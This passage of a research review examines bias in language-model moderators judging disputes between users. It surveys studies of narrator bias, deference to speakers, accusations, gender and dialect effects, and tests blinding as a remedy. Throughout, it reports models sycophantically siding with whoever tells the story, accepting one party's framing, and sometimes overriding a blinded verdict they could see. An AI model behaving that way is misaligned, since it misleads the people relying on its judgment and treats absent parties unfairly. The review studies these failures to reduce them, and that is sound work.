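Some of the effect could also come from the answer format rather than from any favour to the narrator. To blame the narrator, a model had to answer "Me", which is a strange thing for a chatbot to say about somebody else. The detection question didn't offer "Me" as an answer, and it was the one question whose results hardly changed. GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral answered "Me" without much trouble, so the format can't be an obstacle for every model, but it would be good to see the result without it.

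### Two narrators, two acquittals

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *ELEPHANT* by having models judge whole stories. They started with 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had sided with the writer of every post. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. The models saw one version at a time and judged whether its writer was in the wrong.

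In one pair, a daughter asks if she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the flipped version, the mother asks if she was wrong to say that. GPT-4o cleared both, while Google's Gemini cleared only the daughter.

Eleven models cleared both sides an average of 48 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so least often, at 15 percent each. GPT-5 was at 22 percent, GPT-4o at 40 and Llama 3 8B at 68. Size didn't help much, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama was at 67 percent.

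These figures are harder to interpret because the flipped version changes more than the narrator. When GPT-4o writes the wrongdoer's side, it may soften or omit some facts, and then clearing both writers could be a reasonable response to two different stories. Real complainants also soften and omit facts, so the test is realistic, but it measures the effect of a one-sided story as well as narrator bias in the strict sense.

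The score also counts only cases in which the model acquits both narrators, so a model that condemned every narrator would get a perfect score despite being just as inconsistent. The low rates for Claude and Gemini might partly reflect harsher judging in general.

In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) audited the benchmark and extended it to DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. R1 sided with both narrators less often. Reasoning may well help, but it can't be the only factor, since Gemini 1.5 Flash doesn't reason this way and tied for the lowest rate in the original study.

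When the models could answer freely instead of giving a one-word verdict, they accepted the framing of both narrators in 76 percent of pairs. GPT-5 did so in 81 percent, even though its verdicts were among the most consistent. A moderator could reach the right decision about B and still describe the events in A's terms. That matters if a human reviewer relies on the model's summary, or if B receives an explanation that treats A's story as fact.

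Some evidence suggests that the problem lasted into 2026. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of people asking its model Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations overall but 25 percent of those about relationships. The classifier's criteria included whether Claude pushed back and kept its position when challenged. The study didn't compare these conversations with versions told by the other person, so it doesn't show how often Claude would have taken that person's side. But conversations about relationships usually resemble complaints because they involve judging someone who isn't there.

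### When neither party is the user

Two related papers suggest that reading a thread instead of talking with A or B, where it might try to please the user it's talking to, doesn't fully protect a moderator from bias toward whoever tells the story.

*From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) tested five small models in two ways on 790 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In one test, the model read an answer as a bare statement and judged whether the statement was correct. In the other, it read a two-line dialogue in which Speaker 1 asked the question and Speaker 2 gave the same answer, and it judged whether Speaker 2 was correct.

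GPT-4o mini accepted 20 percent of the false answers when they were presented as statements and 33 percent when they were attributed to a speaker. Its acceptance of true answers also rose, from 60 to 75 percent. Its average accuracy hardly changed because the gain on true answers roughly offset the loss on false ones. Mistral Small 3 and Gemma 3 12B behaved similarly, but Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more critical of speakers.

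The follow-up, *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), includes a test much closer to the neighbourhood dispute. On the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting, people post screenshots of a private conversation and ask if they are overreacting to the other person. The researchers collected 280 of these posts and replaced "I" and "me" with speaker labels. They then wrote a verdict saying that the other person was or wasn't overreacting. The model judged the verdict as a statement half the time and as the poster's opinion the other half.

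The score for this difference adds the rise in agreement with correct verdicts to the rise in agreement with incorrect ones. A score of zero means that who gave the verdict made no difference. On the Reddit conflicts, GPT-4o mini scored 31, GPT-4o 58, Qwen2.5 7B 69 and Gemma 3 12B 86. Gemma's agreement rose by about 31 points when the poster's verdict was correct and by 55 points when it was wrong.

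The researchers used a fairly crude standard for a correct verdict. If the forum thought the poster was not overreacting, the researchers assumed the other person was, but in some quarrels both people are overreacting or neither is. This problem does not invalidate the overall score, because it counts extra agreement with either verdict.

The effect also depends a lot on the subject. GPT-4o scored minus 53 on graduate-level science questions, meaning it became much more sceptical of a claim when it came from a speaker. A platform couldn't assume that a model that is sceptical of people's claims about physics will also be sceptical of their claims in a quarrel.

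In the example thread, a moderator may therefore answer "Is A right that B kept the money?" and "Did B keep the money?" differently, although the evidence is the same. Asking whether B is right that A is a stalker could produce the same bias in B's favour. The bias comes from attributing the claim to somebody, so it would occur even if the moderator's input never included the word "I".

*From Fact to Judgment* also tested how models respond to objections. After each correct answer, the researchers told the model, without giving a reason, that it was incorrect and should reevaluate. Accuracy fell substantially for all five models. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 31 percent of the true statements before the objection and 0.1 percent after it. These are small models, and larger ones may change their answers less often, though GPT-3.5 also changed its answer about the joke in *LLM-Mod*.

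### When models turn against the user

The best counter-evidence comes from *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026). In its prompts, the user and a friend have bet on a factual question, so favouring the user explicitly makes the friend lose. The model reads what each of them said and must answer who wins. Each person is right in exactly half the prompts, so an unbiased model should name the user as the winner 50 percent of the time.

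Averaged over the researchers' prompts, a Gemini 2.5 model decided the bet in the user's favor 56 percent of the time and GPT-4o 53 percent, but Mistral Large did so only 45 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 43 percent. Claude wrongly ruled against the user in about 17 percent of cases and wrongly ruled for the user in about 3 percent. When the researchers removed the bet and had the user ask only "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?", the bias against the user disappeared.

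Some models seem to overcorrect when agreeing with the user would visibly harm somebody else. Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that the people who rate answers during training follow guidelines about fairness, which could have taught the models to protect the absent party. They didn't test this. Bets on factual questions are also very different from accusations of theft, and the model usually knows the answer to a question like how many ribs humans have. Still, when A accuses B, helping A clearly harms B, so A can't count on an advantage from being the narrator, and with some models complaining might even hurt A's case.

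All four models also leaned towards whichever claim came last, which in the neighbourhood thread would be B's. For GPT-4o, the effect of order was not significant when the user was right. When the user was wrong, Gemini declared the user the winner 12.5 percent of the time if the user's claim came first and 23.9 percent if it came second.

A smaller study, *What Did They Mean?* (2026), found that models erred in both directions when interpreting social situations. It collected 72 responses to descriptions of ambiguous behaviour by friends, colleagues, teachers and others. In 63 of them, the model gave a more definite interpretation than the description supported. Sometimes it built the user's tentative suspicion into a full explanation, and sometimes it replaced the suspicion with an innocent or simply different reading, just as confidently. It replaced the suspicion in 4 of the 18 responses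 about teachers and students but in only 1 of 18 about the workplace, though these samples are too small for a reliable comparison. If nobody can tell what happened in a dispute, a moderator that confidently sides against the complainant is no fairer than one that confidently sides with them.

### Why models favour the narrator

Most researchers suspect that this bias comes from preference training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on pairs of answers, rewarding it for producing the kind that people preferred. If people prefer answers that take their side, the model will learn to side with whoever is telling the story.

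People seem to prefer sycophantic models. Cheng (2025) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model rated its responses as higher quality, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship.

The evidence from the training data is weaker. *ELEPHANT* compared preferred and rejected answers in several datasets that developers use to train models. Among answers to requests for advice, the preferred ones validated the user's feelings 38 percent of the time and the rejected ones 33 percent, a real but small difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of events, which is the habit that matters most in a dispute. Small preferences may add up over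 a long training run, but the datasets don't show this.

Cheng and colleagues also found that further preference training could reduce double acquittals, to 23 percent in the best case, by rewarding answers that put responsibility first. This shows that such training can change the behaviour, but not that it caused the behaviour in the first place. Testing that directly would require swapping the narrators for the same model before and after preference training, which none of the studies here did.

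Another possibility, raised by Farzi and colleagues, is that the models picked up the bias from stories people tell online. On forums like r/AmITheAsshole, readers blame the narrator less often than the other people in the story. The imbalance is even greater in the Reddit sample in *DialDefer*, where readers sided with the poster in 250 of 280 cases. A model trained on millions of such posts could learn that whoever says "I" is usually in the right.

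This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only circumstantial. None of these studies trained a model without the forum stories to see if the bias went away. Assuming that the storyteller is right might be sensible for a forum post, but it would be a bad guess for a moderator, because A and B can't each have an 89 percent chance of being the one in the right.

Much of this bias probably arises because the person who tells a story chooses what goes in, and a model that reads only that story has little else to go on. *ELEPHANT* provides some evidence for this by rewriting the posts in the third person. The rate of double acquittals fell from 40 to 35 percent for GPT-4o and from 68 to 64 percent for Llama 3 8B, and rose from 67 to 68 percent for the larger Llama. If the word "I" caused most of the bias, removing it should have made a bigger difference. The Wikipedia experiment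 shows that a label alone can shift a verdict, at least in some small models. But with whole stories, most of the bias seems to come from the content, which a platform would leave unchanged if it only replaced "I" with "User A".

*DialDefer* suggests that it also matters whether the speaker is human. When Rabbani and colleagues changed the speaker labels for GPT-4o mini, names suggesting a particular gender or ethnicity made little difference, but calling the speaker "LLM" instead of "User" lowered the deference score by 17.7 points. The model apparently contradicts people less readily than it contradicts other AI systems. The test covered only one model and one set of factual questions, but a reluctance to contradict people would explain why models defer to speakers who aren't their users.

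These explanations could both be true, and they would call for different remedies. The developer has to fix a bias caused by preference training, but the platform can address one caused by a one-sided story by asking the other user for their account.

### Does this favour the accuser or the accused?

People who worry about false accusations often say that AI moderators are biased toward the accuser. The experiments on narrators don't quite support that. They show an advantage for the person telling the story, and who that is depends on the stage of the process. (An accusation may also affect a verdict by itself, whoever makes it, but that is a separate effect.)

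The accuser tells the story when a platform acts on a complaint, and the accused tells it when the platform considers an appeal. The Wikipedia results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. With the attack visible, the four models on average blamed the aggressor 70.5 percent of the time when somebody else narrated and 58.5 percent when the aggressor did. If B really is the aggressor, going from A's complaint to B's appeal would therefore spare B from blame in about 12 of every 100 cases, with no new evidence. The figure would be 30 cases with Llama 3.1 8B and only one with GPT-4.1 mini.

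Suppose A is the aggressor and complains first. The bias makes the moderator less likely to blame A, and since the dispute involves only two people, B gets the blame instead. An innocent B may partly clear their name on appeal, though perhaps too late to change the neighbours' minds.

When two users accuse each other, a user has an advantage if the moderator reads only their account, since both are accusers and neither gains from that role alone. If the platform acts on the first complaint it receives, each user has a reason to file first, and the more practised one will probably do so. If the platform reads both accounts together, neither user has that advantage, but the one whose account it reads second may benefit from coming last.

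The risk of narrator bias also depends on what the moderator reads and what it has to decide. If it reads the original thread with both usernames and decides only whether a post breaks a rule, its task resembles the detection question in the Wikipedia experiment, where the narrator made almost no difference. The risk is much greater if it reads A's complaint and has to say who is to blame. Platforms that ask their moderators only whether a post breaks a rule get some protection from narrator bias without fixing the model.

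Narrator bias could also make an appeals system look better than it is. If the moderator bans B after A complains, then lifts the ban after B appeals, the platform will probably record a corrected mistake, even though the moderator may only have agreed with each user in turn.

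## How an accusation, a defence and the identity of the accused change the verdict

Even a moderator that favours neither narrator could treat B unfairly just because A has made an accusation. B's answer may then change the verdict again, and so may details unrelated to the money, such as B's gender or dialect.

### Suspicion before and after an accusation

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of an accusation by asking a model to assess the accuser and the accused just before it and again just after. They used Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly "wolves" and the others, the villagers, try to identify them through discussion. Language models played 200 seven-player games, each with two wolves. From the discussions, the researchers collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced a suspicion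 about another or directly accused them of being a wolf.

They then showed other models the game as a villager would have seen it, stopping just before one of these messages. Each model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly believed to be a villager) to +3 (strongly believed to be a wolf). After reading the message, it reported how far each belief had moved, again from −3 to +3. The researchers tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters.

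A direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by 0.98 on average when the accuser was a villager, and by 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. Voicing a vaguer suspicion had at most half the effect. Accusing somebody also lowered suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 for villagers and 0.34 for wolves, so a wolf who made a direct accusation benefited from both effects.

When the models already trusted an accuser, their suspicion of the target rose by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). That is partly reasonable, because a model that has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no reason to discount what the wolf says. But it also hardly mattered whether the accusation was true. Suspicion rose by 0.94 when trusted villagers accused wolves and by 0.96 when they mistakenly accused other villagers. If A is a respected member of the group who has honestly misunderstood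 what happened to the money, B may look as guilty as if A were right.

Larger models were better at resisting accusations from players they already distrusted. When a distrusted wolf accused someone, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the target and more suspicious of the wolf. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer still became more suspicious of the target.

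Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on six closed frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the average change in suspicion of the target. The rows on trust combine direct accusations with vaguer suspicions.

| Source of the message | Open-weight models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Villager, direct accusation | +0.98 | +0.52 |
| Wolf, direct accusation | +0.74 | −0.13 |
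| Trusted villager | +0.94 | +0.63 |
| Trusted wolf | +0.96 | +0.81 |
| Distrusted villager | +0.33 | −0.46 |
| Distrusted wolf | +0.14 | −0.62 |

The frontier models were much harder to fool overall, but a wolf who had won their trust could still turn them against an innocent player. They also overcorrected. When a villager they distrusted accused someone, they became less suspicious of the target, and their suspicion of the accuser rose by 1.14. A genuine victim with a poor reputation could therefore do better by staying silent. For example, if A had an old suspension for rudeness, such a moderator might count A's accusation in B's favour.

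Every Werewolf player knows that there are two wolves, whereas in a neighbourhood group there may be no thief. Accusations are also central to the game, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the effect. The models saw their own earlier ratings, which may have anchored the later ones. The researchers measured changes in a rating, not decisions to punish anyone, so a rise of 0.98 doesn't mean that a moderator would ban B.

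The experiment also measured only one message at a time. In the thread, A and B accuse each other, so each accusation could raise suspicion of one user and improve the standing of the other. The results don't show which effect would be stronger.

### When the accused answers

Giving B a chance to reply is the usual safeguard against a one-sided accusation. Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested how much difference a reply makes, using a benchmark, JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote the benchmark's 500 controversial criminal cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case had two versions with the same facts and evidence but different defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it.

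Twenty models then played 12 invented jurors, whose politics ranged from very conservative to very liberal. Each juror picked a charge from a list or chose "not guilty". The models judged each case with and without a statement from the defendant, making 432,000 decisions in total.

A legal expert gave every charge a severity from 0 to 15 so that the verdicts could be compared. Zero meant not guilty, scores up to 5 were misdemeanours and anything higher was a felony. The effect of a statement is the severity of the verdict without it minus the severity with it, so a positive number means that speaking helped the defendant.

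The statement usually didn't change the verdict. Depending on the model, 68 to 86 percent of verdicts stayed the same, and the share was at least 70 percent in 16 of the 20 models. When verdicts did change, they often became harsher, and the average verdict was harsher in 15 of the 20 models. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the statement led to a milder verdict in 8 percent of cases and a harsher one in 14 percent.

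The average changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points milder for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. The mean across all 20 models was about 0.1 points harsher. Some of the individual changes are probably random variation between runs.

A model may consider the defendant's statement and still keep its verdict. The statements were emotional appeals of about 15 sentences that asked for sympathy, justified the defendant's conduct or expressed remorse, and they were not designed to introduce new evidence. If guilty and innocent people would make much the same appeal, it is almost no evidence either way and shouldn't change the verdict. The models had no first impression to hold on to, because they judged the versions with and without the statement separately. That weakens Wu's comparison with human jurors who make up their minds early.

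The harsher verdicts are more troubling. Some jurors treated remorse as a confession, and others treated an emotional speech as a performance. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant when it didn't see his statement and convicted him when it did, citing "his own admission". That can be fair if the defendant did admit to something, but it is unfair if the juror mistook regret that somebody got hurt for an admission of guilt.

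People reacted in much the same way. Wu gave 25 of the cases to 12 Americans without legal training, and the statement left 70 percent of their verdicts unchanged, made 13 percent milder and 17 percent harsher. When people became more lenient, the most common reason was that the statement had helped them recognise a legal justification. A human moderator might therefore be no better than a model at considering B's defence.

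This suggests that how much a right to answer helps the accused depends heavily on what the platform asks. If it invites B to "tell us your side", B may write that they are devastated and sorry for the pain this has caused the family. An innocent person could naturally write that, but it might count against them. It would be safer to ask what happened to the 4,000 dollars, when B handed it over, and who can confirm that, because B could then answer with evidence, such as a receipt. JuryBench didn't test answers of this kind, so it doesn't show how well they would work.

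How the platform presents the two sides can also affect the verdict. According to *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), models that predict criminal verdicts usually learn from the facts as prosecutors state them, even in cases that end in acquittal. Earlier systems leaned substantially towards guilty verdicts. A platform could create the same problem by labelling A's complaint "facts" and B's reply "statement", because the moderator would treat the disputed claim as settled before reading B's reply.

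### Do complainants win because they usually deserve to?

In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on real disputes over internet domain names that human experts had decided. In a typical case, a trademark owner complains that another person, the respondent, has registered a domain name very close to the trademark, and the respondent defends the registration. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, publishes the decisions.

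The researchers took 351 cases from 2021 in which the respondent had formally replied. They gave the models a summary of the facts and both sides' arguments, without the outcome, and asked which party was stronger. Mistral 7B chose the complainant in all but two cases. The best result came from Llama 3 8B, with a prompt that told it to rate every argument as strong or weak before deciding, but it still chose the respondent in only 31 percent of the cases that respondents had won.

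One innocent explanation for a model leaning towards complainants is that they won 234 of the 351 cases, or two thirds, so leaning towards them would often be right.

Llama's reported overall accuracy of 72 percent and recall of 0.31 imply that it chose the respondent in only about 15 percent of cases, although respondents had won 33 percent. They also imply that it ruled against about 81 of the 117 respondents who had deserved to win (69 percent), but against only about 17 of the 234 deserving complainants (7 percent).

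The innocent explanation could still account for those numbers. A judge who has to name a winner but can't tell who is right will make the fewest mistakes by always choosing the usual winner. A better test is a second set of cases in *DRAssist*, 104 disputes between Indian car owners and their insurers. Policyholders won 66 percent of those, almost exactly the same share. If the models were only following the odds, they should have favoured policyholders just as heavily.

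With the same prompt about rating arguments, a majority vote of the three models was right in 80 percent of the insurance cases. Its F1 score, averaged over the two parties, was 0.78, compared with a best score of 0.62 in the domain-name cases. When the researchers simply asked which party was stronger, Mistral was right in only 44 percent of the insurance cases. Always choosing the policyholder would have scored 66 percent, so Mistral clearly wasn't doing that. The two-thirds split can't fully explain what happened to respondents.

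Pawar and colleagues left the cause for future work, but the models' training data may explain it. The researchers started with 3,681 domain-name decisions and discarded the great majority, mainly because the respondent had never replied. Respondents who don't reply usually lose, so a model trained on many such decisions could have learned to rule against respondents, including the minority who did defend themselves.

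If that is right, platforms could easily repeat the mistake. Many accused users presumably ignore the notice or have already abandoned the account. A moderator that learned from the outcomes of those cases could treat B as likely to lose, even if B replied within the hour and attached a receipt.

The evidence has weaknesses. All three models are small or old, and trademark law has little in common with accusations of theft. The summaries also came from written decisions, whose writers knew the outcome and may have described the losing side less favourably. But the disputes were real, and both sides had argued their case, so they are closer to adjudication on a platform than Werewolf or invented trials are.

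### The same misconduct by a man and by a woman

In *Harsher on Male?* (2026), Si, Wang and colleagues describe GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which a narrator who has clearly behaved badly describes what they did and asks if it was reasonable. Some scenarios are about couples and include financial control, invasion of privacy and emotional blackmail. The rest take place in public or at work and include false accusations and taking credit for a colleague's work. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

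Ten models answered in their own words, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers. In the scenarios about couples, the models fully blamed male narrators about 23 percentage points more often than female ones. GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90 percent of the men and 68 percent of the women. The gap was widest for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, at 77 percent of men and 39 percent of women, and narrowest for Kimi 2.5, at 96 and 88 percent. Women also received more empathy and more explanations of why they might have acted as they did.

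In the public scenarios, the gap in full blame shrank to about 6 points, and the models rated the misconduct as almost equally serious. In the scenarios about couples, however, they rated the man's conduct 0.4 points worse on a five-point scale.

Checks by Si and colleagues largely supported the pattern. GPT-5.4 found differences in the same direction as Gemini in 97.5 percent of comparisons. Three human annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing the narrator's gender, and their majority view agreed with Gemini's scores for full blame in 78 percent of pairs. Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to have wider gaps, and reasoning before answering didn't reliably narrow them.

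Still, the benchmark measures something narrower than bias against accused men. The narrator has already confessed, so the models never have to decide who did it. In the scenarios about couples, both genders change at once, so a man who mistreats his girlfriend becomes a woman who mistreats her boyfriend. The 23 points could therefore come from a stricter standard for men, more concern for female victims, or both.

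*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) varied the gender of the writer and of the other person in posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong. When a swap changed the verdict, the change favoured the woman in 64 percent of cases for DeepSeek and 73 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, with the other models in between. These percentages don't show how often a swap changed the verdict. The other person's gender mattered more than the writer's.

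That fits GAMA-Bench's results, where the public scenarios changed only the narrator's gender and produced a much smaller gap. The public scenarios also differ in subject, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But a platform that tested its moderator only by changing the gender of the accused could miss much of the bias. It would have to test every combination of A and B.

In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026), one OpenAI model detected abuse least often when the victim was a man, in 12 percent of cases. Men could therefore be at a disadvantage both when accused and when reporting abuse. However, Llama 4 detected abuse most often when both partners were women. A simple bias towards seeing men as the abusers would have produced the highest rate for a male abuser and a female victim.

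The speaker's gender can also affect whether a model accepts a factual claim. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) asked six models to label statements true or false and changed only the gender in the speaker's job title. Between 5.8 and 23.6 percent of the labels changed, depending on the model and the comparison. Even GPT-4.1 mini, the most stable of the six, labelled one false statement true when it came from a "Male Judge" but false when it came from a "Judge" or a "Female Judge".

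Five of the models leaned significantly in one direction. Llama 3.2 3B changed almost a quarter of its labels with no clear pattern. It doesn't systematically favour men or women, but a user can still lose a dispute because of a word in their profile.

### Race and dialect

A moderator may be able to guess a user's background from their writing alone. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other a standard American English version written by paid annotators. Three models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as aggression, rudeness, intelligence and articulateness.

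When the models rated the tweets separately, they scored those in African American English worse on nearly every trait, though most of the differences were small or moderate. The differences generally grew when the models rated both tweets in a pair together, with an average increase of 52 percent for DeepSeek V3.

Reading A's and B's accounts together is a good way to stop the first complainant from getting an advantage, but it also puts their writing side by side. If A writes in standard English and B doesn't, B may seem ruder or more aggressive in comparison, and judging whether someone broke a rule against personal attacks depends partly on that impression. The experiment doesn't show that the models would have ruled against B, because they rated traits rather than rule violations and the tweets contained no accusations. The models were also small or are now old.

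None of the experiments described so far used verdicts from a moderator working on a platform. The closest evidence on race comes from older classifiers trained on real tweets. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by such classifiers. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. These results show how easily the bias can get into a moderation tool, but they don't measure how common it is in today's language models.

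The old and new findings conflict on whether identifying a message's dialect reduces bias. Sap and colleagues found that people were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning which dialect it was probably in. But when Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialects in a side-by-side comparison, two of the three models showed larger differences than they had without the labels. Telling a language-model moderator the dialect could therefore make it more biased.

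A user's identity is sometimes relevant. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a model had to choose which of two posts containing the same racial slur needed human review more urgently. In one answer, it treated a post by a Black woman as very different because of her race. In another, it treated both posts as equally direct attacks. Many people would agree with the first answer, since a slur can mean something else when a member of the targeted group uses it. So removing every sign of identity would make some decisions about language worse, although it should do no harm when the question is who has the 4,000 dollars.

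JuryBench suggests that the identity a prompt gives the model is a further risk. The match between a juror's assigned politics and a defendant's background predicted the effect of a statement more consistently than the statement's emotional power or remorse did. Jurors tended to become more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics, and conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts overall. A moderator has no such politics unless its prompt includes them, but a group's administrators might well tell it to act as "a member of our conservative community". Wu's results suggest that this would change who gets the benefit of the doubt.

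### Why did A post it?

B's reply also claims that A acted out of jealousy. Models seem unlikely to draw that conclusion on their own. Wu and Shi's *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is charging an insurer for treatment that never took place. In some versions, the doctor reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models and people rated the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale.

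The models rated the whistleblower, a doctor, as kinder than people did. Compared with people, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's concern for others about a point higher and self-interest about a point lower. It also rated the doctor's wish to harm the colleague lower. Four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, showed the same tendencies.

The difference was even clearer in a similar story about an insurance employee whose colleagues had misled customers. When people in an earlier study explained in their own words why the employee acted as he did, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of them, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. At most 1 percent of Gemma's answers mentioned such a wish. That share rose to between 55 and 93 percent when Wu and Shi added a single sentence giving the employee a grudge, but was at most 7 percent when they instead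 added a control sentence about moving an armchair.

Wu and Shi tested whether the model suspected malice but had learned not to mention it. They used probes, which are simple programs trained to read a particular motive from a model's internal activity. When the doctor reported the fraud to the clinic or the authorities, the probes and the ratings roughly agreed on self-interest and the wish to harm, so there was no sign of a hidden suspicion. The ratings for duty and concern for others were well above what the probes found. Telling a moderator to be franker about motives would therefore probably not reveal a shrewder judgment of A, and might only produce more claims of malice that the model's internal activity doesn't support.

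This charity towards accusers seems to conflict with the Werewolf results, in which frontier models became more suspicious of some people for making an accusation. The difference could arise because the whistleblower's story states the fraud as a fact, so the accuser must be right, whereas a Werewolf player may be lying. A's accusation is unproven, like the ones in Werewolf, so A can't count on being treated as generously as the whistleblower.

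It also might not hold up after B replies. In the experiment, the grudge was a fact of the story, but in the thread, A's jealousy is only B's claim. Nobody has tested whether a moderator would distinguish between the two. If it doesn't, B could use a single sentence to make it see A as a spiteful neighbour rather than a concerned one, without saying where the money went.

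## Ways to make the verdict independent of who is speaking

Blinding means hiding information from the moderator that should not affect its verdict, such as which user filed the complaint. It is the most direct remedy for narrator bias, because a model can't favour the complainant if it doesn't know who complained. The best test of both approaches suggests that telling the model to be impartial, though simpler, doesn't work.

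### Sixty disputes with both sides always shown

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) created 60 disputes over everyday matters such as an overhanging tree, dirty dishes, a loan or an inheritance. Each dispute had one set of facts, told once from each party's point of view. The model always saw both accounts in full, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side". It had to say which side it would take in one word, "You" or "Them".

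Every dispute came in four versions, for a total of 240 prompts. Each party was labelled "me" in two versions, and each account came first in two. The wording of the accounts never changed, so only the label could cause a consistent shift towards "me".

Christian and Mazor measured the shift in logits. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word before it picks one. The gap between the scores for two words is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, so a gap of 0 means even odds and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

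Labelling a party as "me" instead of "them" moved GPT-4.1's gap by an average of 9.34 points in that party's favour. If the model otherwise had no preference, a shift of that size would raise the party's chance of winning from about 1 percent as "them" to about 99 percent as "me". Qwen2.5 7B shifted by 16.10 points and favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

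These numbers don't show how many verdicts changed, because a model with a strong view could shift by nine points and still give the same answer. Scores for a first word can also exaggerate a bias. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined 924 comparisons in which a model did not naturally open with its verdict. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 89.7 percent of the verdicts forced from the first word, but only 47.5 percent of those the models reached after writing a full response. A moderator that writes out its reasons before deciding may therefore be less biased than Christian and Mazor's figures suggest.

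### Why instructions fail

When Christian and Mazor then had the user tell GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, its bias reversed to 5.94 points against the user. When the user told it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, it still favoured the user by between 2.5 and 6.6 points. Qwen favoured the user by more than 11 points whatever it was told. A platform that adds "be impartial" to its prompt could turn a bias towards one party into a bias against that party, and would not find out without running a test like this one.

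A companion experiment on race and gender suggests why. Across 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, stating the person's race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 points from those it gave without that information. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased the difference to 9.24 points. When the conversation also included a redacted version and the user asked the model to consider only that, the difference was still 7.25 points. Because the model could not reproduce the answers it gave without that information, a platform has to redact the accounts before the moderator sees them.

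### Asking a blinded copy

Showing each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself worked best. The copy read the same two accounts labeled with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The original model, whose context still identified which party was the user, then made the final decision.

GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 79 percent of cases and Qwen followed its own in 85 percent, and the bias became much smaller than with any instruction. Some bias remained, as GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83 percent of the time when the copy sided with the user but 76 percent when it ruled against the user.

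Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they overrode a blinded verdict they could see. That conclusion may be too strong, because the label "my side" was still in the prompt and could have swayed the final decision as it had the original one. Either way, a platform can avoid the problem by using the blinded copy's verdict directly.

The platform also shouldn't leave the redaction to the moderator. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy of themselves, Qwen almost never did so in the disputes, and GPT-4.1 often gave its copy too little information. In the race and gender experiment, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in up to a third of the prompts it wrote for its copy.

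The experiment covered only two models, both well behind current ones, and the two parties, unlike A and B, always described the same facts. Blinding removed the influence of the label, but because the disputes had no official right answer, nobody can tell from these results whether the verdicts became more accurate.

### Four runs on the example thread

For the neighbourhood group, a blinded procedure could work like this:

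1. Collect an account from both users and set the two out in the same format. Leave out who complained.
2. Replace the usernames with two random letters, such as D and Q, including where one user mentions the other. Keep the dates and times, so that the moderator can still tell who posted first.
3. Ask one narrow question. Allow the answers "D", "Q", "both", "neither" and "the evidence does not allow a verdict".
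4. Ask it four times in separate conversations, covering both orders of the accounts and both ways of assigning the letters.
5. Translate the letters back into A and B. Act only if all four verdicts agree, and otherwise abstain or send the case to a person.

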